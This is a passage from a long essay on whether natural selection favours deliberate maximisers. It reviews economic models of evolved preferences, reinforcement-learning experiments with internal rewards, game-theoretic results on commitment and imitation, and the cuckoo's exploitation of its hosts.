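An agent with liking *y* is undecided when its estimate δ is exactly −*y*. The equation says that on those occasions, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. If accepting were usually better when the agent was undecided, then an agent that liked eating slightly more would do better, and selection would keep increasing the liking until the advantage had gone. (The proof assumes that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average.)

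In one of their examples, the probability *p* that eating succeeds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Rejecting always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the agent's signal about rejecting is noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent gives both signals equal weight. When the agent estimates the difference between eating and rejecting as *t*, the true difference averages 1/6 + *t*/2. At *t* = 0 this is 1/6, so an agent that cares only about success should eat when its estimates are tied. A liking for eating of size *y* makes the agent indifferent at *t* = −*y*, where the true difference averages 1/6 − *y*/2. The best liking makes this average zero, which gives *y* = 1/3.

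Without this liking (*y* = 0), the agent succeeds 50% of the time, no more often than if it ate at every opportunity without looking. With *y* = 1/3, it succeeds 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew the true odds would eat whenever *p* was above 1/3 and would succeed 55.6% of the time. The liking therefore recovers four-ninths of the successes the agent loses by misunderstanding the odds.

If the agent that knows the true odds has the same liking, it accepts whenever *p* + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is always, and its success rate falls from 55.6% to 50%. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent that fully understands the causal and statistical structure of its world does strictly better if it values descendants alone, while one that doesn't will nearly always do better with some liking or dislike for the acts themselves. The exception is when its errors happen to cancel out exactly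 where it is undecided, which they show would be a coincidence.

The agent would still need likings even with a better φ. If *y* = 0 and it applies the same increasing rule to both signals, it accepts whenever *s*ₚ is higher than *s*_q, whatever the rule is, so improving φ changes its estimates but not its decisions.

Liking an act corrects the agent's mistake about it, and the strength of the liking need not match the act's importance. In the paper's example, courtship needs no reward of its own if the agent likes sex and knows how to get it. By contrast, an agent has little reliable information that could justify not blinking, so the urge to blink overrides its opinions about blinking within seconds.

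Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that likings fill gaps in prediction, but object to the inference that likings would then be unrelated to fitness. An agent that underrates good acts and overrates bad ones would need to like the good ones and dislike the bad ones. This seems right, although Samuelson and Swinkels themselves expect acts of high average value to be strongly rewarding. They also calculated the best *y* and assumed that selection would find it. Korb and Brumley's simulations are more useful as a test of that assumption. Their simulated agents reproduced with small random changes to *y*, and likings that closed the gap spread in every run in which the population survived. However, the reported correlations between liking and fitness are tiny, around 0.01 in either direction.

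### Why a maximiser can look inconsistent

An agent's judgement of the same act may be more reliable in one setting than in another. Samuelson and Swinkels compare eating a steak that is already on the table with going hunting for one. The hunter probably has good information about this season's dangers, but a diner who decides that food is plentiful and the steak unnecessary could easily be wrong about next year's famine. Selection should therefore favour agents who rely more on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat.

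In the worked case, rejecting succeeds half the time, but the agent's signal about it is noise. The chance of success ranges from 1/8 to 1 for hunting and from 3/8 to 3/4 for eating the steak on the table, with an average of 9/16 for both. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak on the table. If the agent's liking for steak has to be the same in both situations, at 1/8, then the remaining 1/4 for the steak on the table has to come from a displeasure at leaving it uneaten, which the steak's presence sets off. An agent that feels this temptation may go out of its way to avoid a steakhouse even if it is sure that it would order the salad.

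Under the test proposed earlier, a maximiser's choices should fit one consistent ranking. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent always maximises its utility, but how much it values a salad depends on whether there is a steak next to it. An experimenter who recorded only its choices could conclude that it had no stable goal. Inconsistent choices are therefore stronger evidence against a simple ranking of outcomes than against maximising itself.

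### What ancestors knew and what the individual knows

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, preliminary draft) describes selection as an employer setting the terms for a worker. The employer, "Nature", knows facts that have held for many generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. The worker knows local facts, such as where the prey is today. Rayo and Robson state that this is a metaphor for the outcome of a long process of trial and error, and that they do not model the process.

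They distinguish cases by what the individual knows and by how finely its utility can adjust to circumstances. If the individual knew the lasting facts as well as the local ones, it would need to want nothing except offspring. If its utility could depend on every local detail, selection could give it a desire for exactly the right act in each situation, and it would be an automaton with no need to work anything out. Rayo and Robson find both of these unrealistic. They concentrate on an individual that is ignorant of the lasting facts and has a utility function that doesn't change with local ones. Their main theorem says that such an individual will choose the best act, given both kinds of information, if its utility is

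offspring + a term that depends on the act itself.

The theorem needs some assumptions about how evidence and acts are related, for example that doing more of one thing never makes another less worthwhile.

Take an animal deciding how much fat to store for the winter, where its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the ideal amount. Its ancestors' experience points to 10 kilos, the signs it can see this year point to 6, and the ancestral information is three times as precise. The best estimate is a weighted average, 9. An animal that wanted only offspring and knew only this year's signs would store 6. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the extra term is

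−[λ/(1 − λ)] × (*x* − *s*)²,

where *x* is the amount stored, *s* is the amount that ancestral experience favours, and λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. Here λ is 3/4, so the animal should feel a discomfort of 3 × (*x* − 10)² on top of its concern for offspring. It then stores 9 kilos without ever knowing where the 10 came from. If ancestral information were worthless, the extra term would vanish and the animal would want offspring alone. As ancestral information becomes more precise, the extra term comes to outweigh everything else.

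Rayo and Robson's individual loses nothing through its ignorance because it interprets its local evidence perfectly and lacks only the inherited facts. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent misreads its evidence, which no single number can fully correct, so it recovers only part of its loss.

An animal that reflected on its own feelings could count the ancestral evidence twice. Suppose it noticed its discomfort at being thin, correctly inferred that ancestral experience favoured storing 10 kilos, and revised its best estimate to 9. If it still felt the discomfort when it chose, it would store 9.75. Samuelson and Swinkels recognise that feelings contain such information, and suggest that a rational person should consider how much weight to give them. They assume in their model that the agent doesn't do this when it forms its beliefs, and they think it unlikely that our ancestors did so systematically.

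Rayo and Robson also sketch how people might have come to care about what others have. Suppose a second animal sees that the first has stored 9 kilos, while its own reading of the signs suggests 4. The first animal's choice reflects both the ancestral information and evidence that the second never saw. If that evidence was as good as its own, the second animal's best choice is 8, and it will choose 8 if it dislikes differing from its neighbour. This may explain why people pursue something as vague as social standing, although it explains a wish to keep up with others better than a wish to beat them.

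In both models, the individual still wants offspring. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an agent that placed no value on success would be at a disadvantage, and in Rayo and Robson's, offspring remain a separate term. Taken literally, both predict a creature that wants descendants and also likes food. Some people like the idea of grandchildren but don't organise their lives around it. The models fit them only if inherited information was much better than the individual's own, so that liking for acts such as eating came to outweigh the desire for descendants.

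### Too few births to learn from

The models so far concern an agent that acts on its beliefs. An agent could also learn by trial and error, doing more of whatever has worked. Samuelson and Swinkels credit Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, with a different reason why such a learner should not care only about offspring: it has too few of them to learn from.

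Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simple example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on B a third of the time. After five trials of each option, which would produce about fifteen offspring, it still picks B 14% of the time, and after ten of each, with about thirty offspring, it does so 6% of the time. An individual born with a preference for A chooses correctly every time, provided that A was also the better option for its ancestors.

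An intermediate goal such as food gives much faster feedback than fitness. An animal that eats every day can compare two feeding grounds within weeks, and it needs only an inherited taste for nutrients that were correlated with having offspring in the past. This supports one of the commenter's points, that fitness is a poor target for a learner because its results are late and few, and selection should favour targets that the learner can observe often.

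Frequent feedback is useful only if the agent survives it. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people tend to fear snakes more than mushrooms. If one visit to a swamp in a thousand ends in a fatal snakebite, and a mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes the eater ill, the mushroom is deadlier per encounter. But someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will probably get sick, realise the mistake and stop, while someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will notice nothing until the fatal bite. A fear that persists whatever the individual believes is therefore more valuable for the swamp than for the mushroom.

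However, Robson's learner doesn't plan. According to a later critique by the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen, it alternates between two options, keeps a running total of the difference in payoffs, and settles permanently on the option that is ahead once the lead is large enough. The rule uses no beliefs about probabilities. In the example above, an individual that stopped at a lead of two would choose wrongly one time in seventeen. It learns from its utilities but predicts nothing, so it is not a deliberative maximiser in the sense used here.

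### Simulated agents with built-in limits

Computer scientists have tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. They build agents with known defects and search for the goals that suit them best. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate this reward from fitness, a second score they use to judge the agent's whole life. They try many reward functions and keep the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness.

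In their first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. Fitness is the amount of food eaten. A closed box contains food, but the agent has to open it and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions and found that the best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. The agent "played" with the boxes during the half of its life without food and learned where they were, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared. Under some other reward functions, the agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but often neglected to eat.

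This agent, like Robson's learner, has no model of the world. The second experiment is more relevant to the claim about humans because its agent plans. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it is standing on it. It builds a model from experience and, at every step, calculates the best plan according to that model. But the model treats the bird's current observation as all there is to know, so it can't keep track of which corridors the bird has already checked.

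When the only reward was for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The first bird's model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. The best reward function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. With that reward, the same bird with the same faulty model ate 408.7 worms.

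A deliberate maximiser that aimed directly at fitness did more than fifty times worse than chance. This is the most striking support in these studies for the commenter's worry about poor senses and a limited world model. But the researchers fixed the problem by changing the agent's goal, and the agent still planned.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran a longer version of this test and added other defects. In one world, the agent's sensors can't distinguish two neighbouring squares inside a dark room. In another, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, but its model has no way to represent a wind whose direction depends on where the worm is. Their results, converted to worms eaten per 10,000 steps, are:

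| World | Random movement | Planner rewarded only for eating | Same planner, best reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the hidden-worm world, the comparison agent remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly. In the other two worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares. The low figure of 0.09 comes from runs of 200,000 steps, in which the bird ate fewer than two worms on average. Giving the bird a life twenty times longer hardly helped, because it was still stuck.

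For the dark room and the fan, the best reward functions strongly penalised visiting places where the agent's predictions had been going wrong, and the agent learned to take a longer route around them. A reward function tuned for one of these worlds also worked well in the other, as did a version with its numbers rounded off. Selection could therefore plausibly produce a general dislike of confusing places, since it doesn't have to fit one environment exactly.

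In one experiment, the bird could now see the worm, and the number of steps it could plan ahead was varied. The longest route to a worm took eight steps. With no planning, the bird moved randomly whatever its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it did as well as possible with a reward only for eating. In between, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. The advantage of a substitute goal therefore disappeared once the bird could plan far enough ahead, as we would expect from Samuelson and Swinkels' result. Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the same holds for unbounded agents in general.

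The last experiment used a standard problem of swinging a jointed arm above a line. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail except the coarsest. It helped even at the finest level tested, though the learning method still had limits there.

The size of the improvement in these scores is much more informative than the fact that there was one. A reward function that rewarded only eating was always among the candidates, so the best one could not do worse, except through errors in the search. The researchers also chose what the other candidates could reward with each agent's defect in mind.

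### Why maximise at all?

Samuelson and Swinkels' model and Rayo and Robson's both assume that the individual takes the act with the highest expected utility, and are used to work out what that utility should contain. They can therefore explain why people want food and sex as well as children, but they can't show that selection would have favoured maximisers over creatures that work in some other way, because neither model includes such creatures.

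Rayo and Robson come closest to comparing maximisers with agents that don't maximise. In their model, an automaton with a fixed response to every situation does exactly as well as an individual that weighs up its options. They argue, speculatively by their own account, that an intelligent animal would be more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions. They also say that the mechanism humans have may be a harmless accident of ancestry.

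Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson's earlier papers on similar grounds. Robson compares flexible maximisers with mindless automata, but Vromen sees no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automata. He takes a third possibility from evolutionary psychology and Gigerenzer's work on simple rules. People may have many specialised mechanisms, each of which responds to its own kind of situation. An agent that follows a rule such as "in conditions like these do this, and in those do that" can adapt to circumstances without comparing utilities.

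Vromen also suggests a simpler learning rule than Robson's, in which an individual repeats its last choice if the result was satisfying and switches if it wasn't. He concedes that this isn't optimal, since the individual may go on switching forever. But the rule requires no memory of earlier results, and it does fairly well in Robson and Robalino's example. An individual that is satisfied with two offspring and dissatisfied with one will choose the better option two-thirds of the time in the long run, which matches the average for an individual that tries each option once and then commits. If the options swapped places, an individual using the switching rule would adjust, while one with an inborn preference for A would keep choosing what had become the worse option.

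A rule of thumb can even beat the maximiser in Samuelson and Swinkels' own example. The best-tuned maximiser there succeeds 52.5% of the time. A creature that eats whenever the food looks better than 1/3, and ignores the misleading signal about refusing, succeeds 55.6% of the time, the highest rate possible. Its cut-off is a single number, like the liking *y*, and it is hard to see why selection could adjust one and not the other. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that knowledge is harder to build into a brain than tastes are, but this creature doesn't know any more than theirs does.

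Robson argues for utility functions on the grounds that they let individuals use local information. Robson and Robalino restate the argument in a model of diet, in which an animal has to divide its time between several foods and choose where to look for each. The way the foods combine to produce offspring stays the same for many generations, so selection can build it into the animal's utility. The places where each food is plentiful change too quickly for selection to follow, but the animal can see where they are. With the right utility function, it can then work out the best places to look and the best use of its time. A fixed instruction to dig for roots on the eastern slope would fail once the roots were somewhere else.

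Samuelson and Swinkels' example can show how much local information would be needed. Suppose that on some occasions the signal about refusing is noise, as before, while on others the chance of success from refusing varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the signal reports it exactly. The agent can't tell which kind of occasion it is facing. Selection tunes the maximiser's liking for the act, and tunes the cut-off of the creature that ignores the second signal. Their success rates are then:

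| Occasions on which the second signal is accurate | Maximiser with the best liking | One-signal rule with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 55.6% |
| Half | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| All | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The rule and the maximiser do almost equally well when half the occasions have an accurate signal. The maximiser does better than the rule if accurate signals are more common than that, and worse if they are rarer. Any extra energy the maximiser spends comparing options would shift the balance towards the rule. So Robson's argument is sound, but whether it favours maximising depends on how often ancestral humans had good local information that a simple rule would have ignored.

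Vromen and Robson also disagree about whether using utilities would save a brain resources. In a 2002 paper that Vromen quotes, Robson argues that an animal with utilities needs only one for each possible bundle of goods, while an animal with an inborn choice for every pair of bundles needs 45 choices for ten bundles and 4,950 for a hundred. Vromen replies that there is no reason to suppose inborn responses work pair by pair. He adds that the animal with utilities must compare them each time it chooses, which he thinks Robson leaves out. Neither has measurements of the resources a brain uses for either method.

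Robson's 2001 paper also shows that if any rule leads to the best evolutionary outcome under every possible distribution of payoffs, the right utility function must be implicit in it. Here "implicit" means only that an observer could describe the rule's choices as maximising that function, so the result doesn't establish whether selection would produce deliberate maximisers.

Nearly all of this work leaves out opponents. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that an agent's success doesn't depend on what others in the population do, and the worms in the simulations don't learn to hide from the birds. A strong liking for steak, or a rule of eating whatever looks good enough, is safe without opponents, but a rival who knew about either could use it to lure the agent into a trap.

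## Game theory: does selection favour maximisers among opponents?

A liking that rivals know about can help or harm its owner, depending on how they respond to it. If they know that someone will fight for a steak no matter what, they may leave the steak alone.

Economists study this question with models that separate an agent's preferences from its material payoff, such as food or money. Each agent takes the action that best serves its preferences, given what it expects others to do. Everyone's actions together determine the payoffs, and agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, who inherit their preferences. If wanting something other than the payoff leads to a higher payoff, that preference spreads.

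### A liking that makes a rival back down

Suppose two producers sell the same good, which costs nothing to make and has a price of 12 minus their combined output. If a producer wants only profit and expects its rival to make *y*, its best output is (12 − *y*)/2. When both reason this way, each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose one of them likes producing for its own sake and values this at 3 a unit. It acts as if the price were 3 higher, so its best output is (15 − *y*)/2. A rival that knows this expects the extra output and produces less. They settle at outputs of 6 and 3, which lowers the price to 3. The one that likes producing earns an actual profit of 18, and its rival earns 9.

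The liking works because it changes how much the producer would choose to make. A producer that cared only about profit couldn't get the same result by announcing that it would make 6. If the rival cut its output to 3, the producer would earn more by making 4.5. The rival can work this out, so it would ignore the announcement.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove that this example is typical. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status, some amount of the distortion raises the player's real payoff. A small departure from the player's best action barely lowers their payoff, and other players' reactions to the distortion usually have a larger effect. In the duopoly, a liking for output worth 0.3 a unit raises the player's payoff by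 0.38 if the rival reacts to it, and lowers it by 0.02 if the rival doesn't.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. The theorem requires that players can adjust their actions by small amounts, since a slight distortion may change nothing when someone can only fight or flee. It also doesn't predict which distortion will help. If a little altruism raises a player's payoff in some game, a little spite will usually lower it. The theorem shows only that a population won't settle on wanting only the payoff.

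For games like the duopoly, however, Heifetz and colleagues work out where selection ends up. A liking of 3 is best when the rival has none, but less is better once rivals have likings too, and the population settles at 2.4. (They prove this for goods that are not perfect substitutes, but the same algebra works here.)

| What the producers want | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
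| One values output at 3, and its rival knows | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| One values output at 3, and its rival doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both value output at 3, and both know | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Both value output at 2.4, and both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Selection therefore leaves everyone earning 11.52 instead of 16, even though the liking raised its holder's earnings at every step. The outcome is better when one player's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose each unit one player makes raises the other's price by half a unit instead of lowering it by one. Selection again favours a liking for output, this time worth about 1.09, but everyone's earnings rise from 64 to about 66.6.

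### Whether rivals can see the liking

If the rival can't see the liking, the rival keeps producing 4. The other producer then makes 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by wanting only profit. The liking was an advantage only because it led the rival to produce less.

Heifetz and colleagues also solve cases in which players recognise each other's preferences only some of the time. In the duopoly, the liking that selection favours falls from 2.4 to 1.26 if players recognise preferences in half their encounters, and to 0.26 if they do so in a tenth. It disappears only if players never recognise each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues report that Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) also found, in other settings, that wanting the real payoff is evolutionarily stable when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya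 (2007) confirmed this in a more general model.

This conclusion is about behaviour, though. A creature that made 4 out of habit would earn as much as one that did so by calculation, so hidden preferences don't in themselves favour a deliberate maximiser.

Rare glimpses of a rival's preferences can matter even when players choose between only a few actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people do best together by cooperating, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. A newcomer to a population of cheats might cooperate with anyone it recognises as its own kind and cheat everyone else. It would do as well as a cheat when it meets a cheat, and better than a cheat would when it recognises its own kind. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the other player's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if players receive it very rarely. Pardo's *A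 note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal doesn't do this, however often players receive it.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can benefit people by revealing how they will act. Suppose a thief takes a goat, and chasing him would harm the herder more than losing the goat. A herder who calculates will let the goat go, so a thief who knows this can steal from him safely. A herder with a violent temper will chase the thief anyway and end up worse off, but a thief who knows about his temper will steal from someone else. The temper benefits the herder if thieves learn of it without robbing him first.

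But a calm herder could pretend to have a temper and get the protection without ever having to chase anyone. If anyone can send the signal without giving anything up, others should ignore it, and selection again favours wanting the real payoff. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this objection to Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001).

Frank answers that the signs of emotion are hard to fake because they are part of automatic reactions, such as a surge of adrenaline, tense muscles and faster breathing. These reactions also prepare the body for danger. Someone who could control them to hide or fake an emotion might lie without blushing, but would be slower to react to a predator.

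Heifetz and colleagues model this by subtracting *c* times the square of the gap between a player's real liking and the one it displays from that player's payoff. In the duopoly, if *c* is 1, selection produces a real liking of 1.96 and a displayed one of 2.45. If *c* is 0.1, the real liking falls to 0.74 but the displayed one rises to 2.58. If *c* is 0, the real liking disappears. Everyone exaggerates and expects others to do the same, so a player who displayed its true liking would lower its payoff by seeming to have an even weaker one.

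The model therefore supports Frank if faking reduced fitness enough, but it assumes this reduction without measuring it. The reduction must be large enough even for good actors, since an inherited talent for acting would spread if faking reduced their fitness only slightly.

### Habits that exploit maximisers

The players so far are all maximisers, though some have odd goals. But a player that maximises nothing can exploit them just as well. Suppose a producer always makes 6 units. A profit-maximiser who knows this does best by making 3, and the first producer earns 18, as much as the producer that valued output at 3 a unit.

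The commenter's argument needed a case like this. The maximiser is easy to exploit because it reliably chooses the best response to whatever others do. A rival that always made 4 would earn 8 against the stubborn producer, compared with the maximiser's 9, but it would limit the stubborn producer to 12. Being stubborn is therefore much less attractive among rivals that don't give way.

But two stubborn producers, who always make 6, drive the price to zero and earn nothing when they meet. In a population where pairs meet at random and a share *p* is stubborn, a stubborn producer averages 18(1 − *p*) and a maximiser averages 9*p* + 16(1 − *p*). These averages are equal when *p* is 2/11, or about 18%. Stubborn producers do better than maximisers and increase when they are rarer than that, and they do worse and decline when they are more common. Selection therefore keeps both types, with equal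 average payoffs.

The maximisers' preferences can also evolve. Once their liking has reached 2.4, a producer with a fixed habit does best against them by always making 4.8. It then earns 11.52, the same as the maximisers earn against each other, so any energy they spent on calculation would put them behind. But if the highest possible price later fell from 12 to 9, the maximisers would cut their output to 3.8 and earn 5.32 against each other, while a producer that kept making 4.8 would earn only 4.32 against them. As with the choice of feeding grounds, maximising is worth more when conditions change.

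### When copying can't be exploited

Another simple rule is to repeat your last move unless the other player earned more, in which case you copy theirs. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper became interested in this rule, the subject of *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), after an experiment in which people played a duopoly game against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated.

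They then asked how badly the cleverest possible opponent could beat an imitator. This opponent knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience and cares only about how much more it earns than the imitator. If even this opponent can't gain much of a lead, no opponent can.

In the duopoly, suppose the opponent makes *x* and the imitator makes *y*. The opponent's lead for that round is

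(12 − *x* − *y*)(*x* − *y*) = (12*x* − *x*²) − (12*y* − *y*²).

Each player's score is in effect 12 times its output minus the square of its output, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. An imitator that starts with an output of 4 scores 32, and the highest possible score is 36, from an output of 6. The opponent can gain a lead of 4 by making 6 in the first round, but the imitator then copies it, and the opponent can never get ahead again. Reaching 6 in several smaller steps gains the same total of 4, however long the game lasts.

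Duersch and colleagues prove similar limits for any symmetric game with two players and two actions, and for many standard models of public goods, arms races and shared resources. The limits fail in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each action in some set loses to another action in the set. An opponent can follow this cycle, staying one step ahead, and win every round. Duersch and colleagues show that an opponent can increase its lead forever only when the game contains such a cycle.

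A maximiser can also be exploited in these games. If it predicts its opponent's moves by a fixed method, an opponent who knows the method can work out its next move and beat it. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances will break even on average against any opponent, without predicting anything.

An imitator can avoid defeat and still do badly. If the opponent makes 6 and the imitator follows, the price is zero and both earn nothing. An opponent that wants high profits would do better to stay at 4, where both earn 16. The imitator also can't find the arrangement in which each makes 3 and earns 18. If the opponent tried making 3 while the imitator made 4, the opponent would earn 15 and the imitator 20, so the imitator would keep making 4.

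A liking for output helps a producer only against opponents who back down, so the producer that has one does badly against such an imitator. As before, it values output at 3 a unit, and in each round it makes the amount it likes best given what the imitator is about to make. It makes 5.5 in the first round and comes out ahead, so the imitator copies it. From then on it makes 4.75 against the imitator's 5.5 and earns 8.3 a round, about half of what it would have earned if it had wanted only profit.

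Duersch and colleagues also cite Schipper (2009), who studied markets in which some firms imitate and others are simple maximisers, choosing the best reply to what everyone did in the previous round. Schipper found that the imitators earn strictly more in the long run. But a more sophisticated maximiser would also consider what its rivals will do next, which these simple maximisers never do.

### The advantage of understanding opponents

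Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, make the strongest case for agents that think about what others want. Their argument depends on agents facing new games. An agent that learns which choices work in each game has to start again when the game changes, but one that has learned what others like can use that knowledge in the new game.

In their simplest model, one player chooses left or right, and another then chooses between the two outcomes available on that side. The outcomes come from a growing list. Each player knows how much it likes each one, but has to work out the other player's preferences by watching what players in that role choose.

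If left can lead to the first player's favourite or least favourite of the four outcomes, and right to one of the two in between, the better choice depends on the other player's preferences. A first player that knows nothing about those preferences will be wrong half the time. If left offers the favourite and the third-best, and right the second-best and the worst, choosing left will be wrong a quarter of the time. If one side offers the two best outcomes, it is better whatever the other player does. These three cases are equally likely if all orderings are, so even the best rule that ignores the other player's preferences chooses wrongly in a quarter of new games.

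An agent that learns preferences has far less to learn than one that learns each game separately. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs that the second player might have to choose between, but 100 million different games. The agent that learns preferences can therefore finish when the other has seen only a tiny fraction of the games.

In Robalino and Robson's model, the number of times people play before the next new outcome appears grows in proportion to the number of outcomes raised to a power, α. In the simple game, if α is between 1 and 3, the agents that learn others' preferences eventually know nearly all of them, while the simpler learners still face almost only new games. The agents that know others' preferences and choose the best reply to them then take over the population, even if their way of thinking puts them at a slight disadvantage in every game. If α is below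 1, new outcomes arrive too quickly for any agents to keep up. If it is above 3, even the simpler learners have seen most games before. In either case, the disadvantage of sophistication may be enough for selection to work against it.

The result holds even if the simple learners calculate perfectly the second time they see a game. They still lose, because they hardly ever see the same game twice.

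Robalino and Robson contrast this with earlier work such as Stahl (1993), in which selection tended to favour players who were less smart but lucky. If an inherited habit happens to be right, its owner does as well as someone who worked out the answer, and better if thinking takes time or energy. The stubborn producer that makes 4.8 is an example. But no habit fixed in advance can be right in every game, so if new games keep appearing, it will eventually be wrong.

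*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that if an agent has a separate habit for each kind of encounter, the resources these habits need add up over its lifetime. If the agent meets enough different situations, a single sophisticated strategy may need fewer resources. Selection would then favour agents that consistently maximise something, which may include other people's welfare, over agents with many habits of the kind Vromen suggested for choices that don't involve opponents. Whether this is right depends on the resources a brain needs to work each way, which are as uncertain here as they were in the dispute between Vromen and Robson.

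Robalino and Robson don't claim to know what happens inside their sophisticated agents. They say the agents could even be philosophical zombies, which behave normally but have no inner experience. A zombie would still be a deliberative maximiser if it used what it had learned about others to predict its best move.

Behaviour in a single familiar situation can't show whether an animal is doing this. Robalino and Robson mention vervet monkeys that give the leopard alarm call when their group is losing a fight, making both groups scatter. A monkey might call because it understands that the others fear leopards. Or it might have given the call by accident during an earlier fight and repeated it because it worked. Observing the monkey in a new situation where the call would be useless or harmful could help distinguish these explanations.

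### Small groups that live together for decades

People in a small group have seen one another angry, generous and afraid many times, so they know who holds grudges without relying on signals such as blushing. The models in which preferences are visible therefore seem closer to ancestral life than the models in which they are hidden, which better fit encounters between strangers. This makes it plausible that selection gave people feelings that a pure maximiser of food or offspring would lack.

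But Heifetz and colleagues' theorem covers a single encounter, and they acknowledge that it gives no clear prediction for indefinitely repeated games, which usually have too many possible outcomes. Long relationships also give a calm maximiser a reason to act as an angry person would and earn a reputation for revenge. If the herder expects to live near the same thieves for thirty years, chasing one of them over a single goat may save him many more. A real temper helps most when the future matters too little to justify the chase, or when he is tempted to let an offence pass just this once.

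Small groups also contain relatives. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) studies agents that give some weight to their own success and some to how well they would do if the other player behaved as they do. It finds that when preferences are hidden, the second weight tends to evolve towards the relatedness between the two players, which is one half for full siblings. If profit in the duopoly is treated as reproductive success, two siblings with that weight would each produce 3.43 and earn 17.6, more than each would earn if both were purely selfish.

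When siblings can see each other's preferences, each makes more if the other is restrained. By the paper's formula, the weight then falls to 0.2, and each makes 3.75 and earns 16.9. Either way, selection doesn't favour maximising only one's own payoff, although these siblings still choose deliberately.

The imitation results only partly fit small groups. People living together can see who does well and what they did, which is all the rule requires. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the result to larger groups, in which a player copies whoever earned the most. But the guarantee covers symmetric games, where everyone has the same options, and many human conflicts are asymmetric. A child can't usefully copy its parent in a dispute over food, and someone hiding can't usefully copy the person searching for them. Fights where every tactic has a counter also probably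 contain the cycles that defeat imitators.

Robalino and Robson's model also fits less well because it assumes large populations that meet at random, so no individual can gain by disguising what it wants. In a band of thirty, someone might turn down a favourite food today so that a rival won't learn of the preference and use it against them. Observed choices would then be less reliable evidence of preferences. But there would be fewer people to learn about, and many more chances to observe each of them. The model's agents also don't infer that someone who prefers figs to nuts and nuts to roots will prefer figs to roots. If they did, they could rank 100 outcomes with fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons instead of 4,950.

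We can't measure how fast new situations arose in ancestral groups on the scale that the model uses. But alliances, marriages and quarrels can combine the same few people and the same few wants in a huge number of ways, which is when knowing what others want is most useful. Against opponents with that knowledge, a maximiser known to always give way would do badly. A temper would remove much of that weakness and still let the person plan.

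## Animal studies: when rivals exploit the cues an animal acts on

A rival can exploit an animal without knowing what the animal wants. Selection will spread behaviours that happen to get more out of a victim than others do. The common cuckoo is the best-studied example. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the female lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and leaves. A few hours after hatching, still naked and blind, her chick pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even though it grows to six times their weight.

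### How one chick gets a whole brood's food

A lone cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested whether the chick's size explains this by replacing warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The parents brought this chick much less food than a cuckoo gets, and about as much as one reed warbler chick gets.

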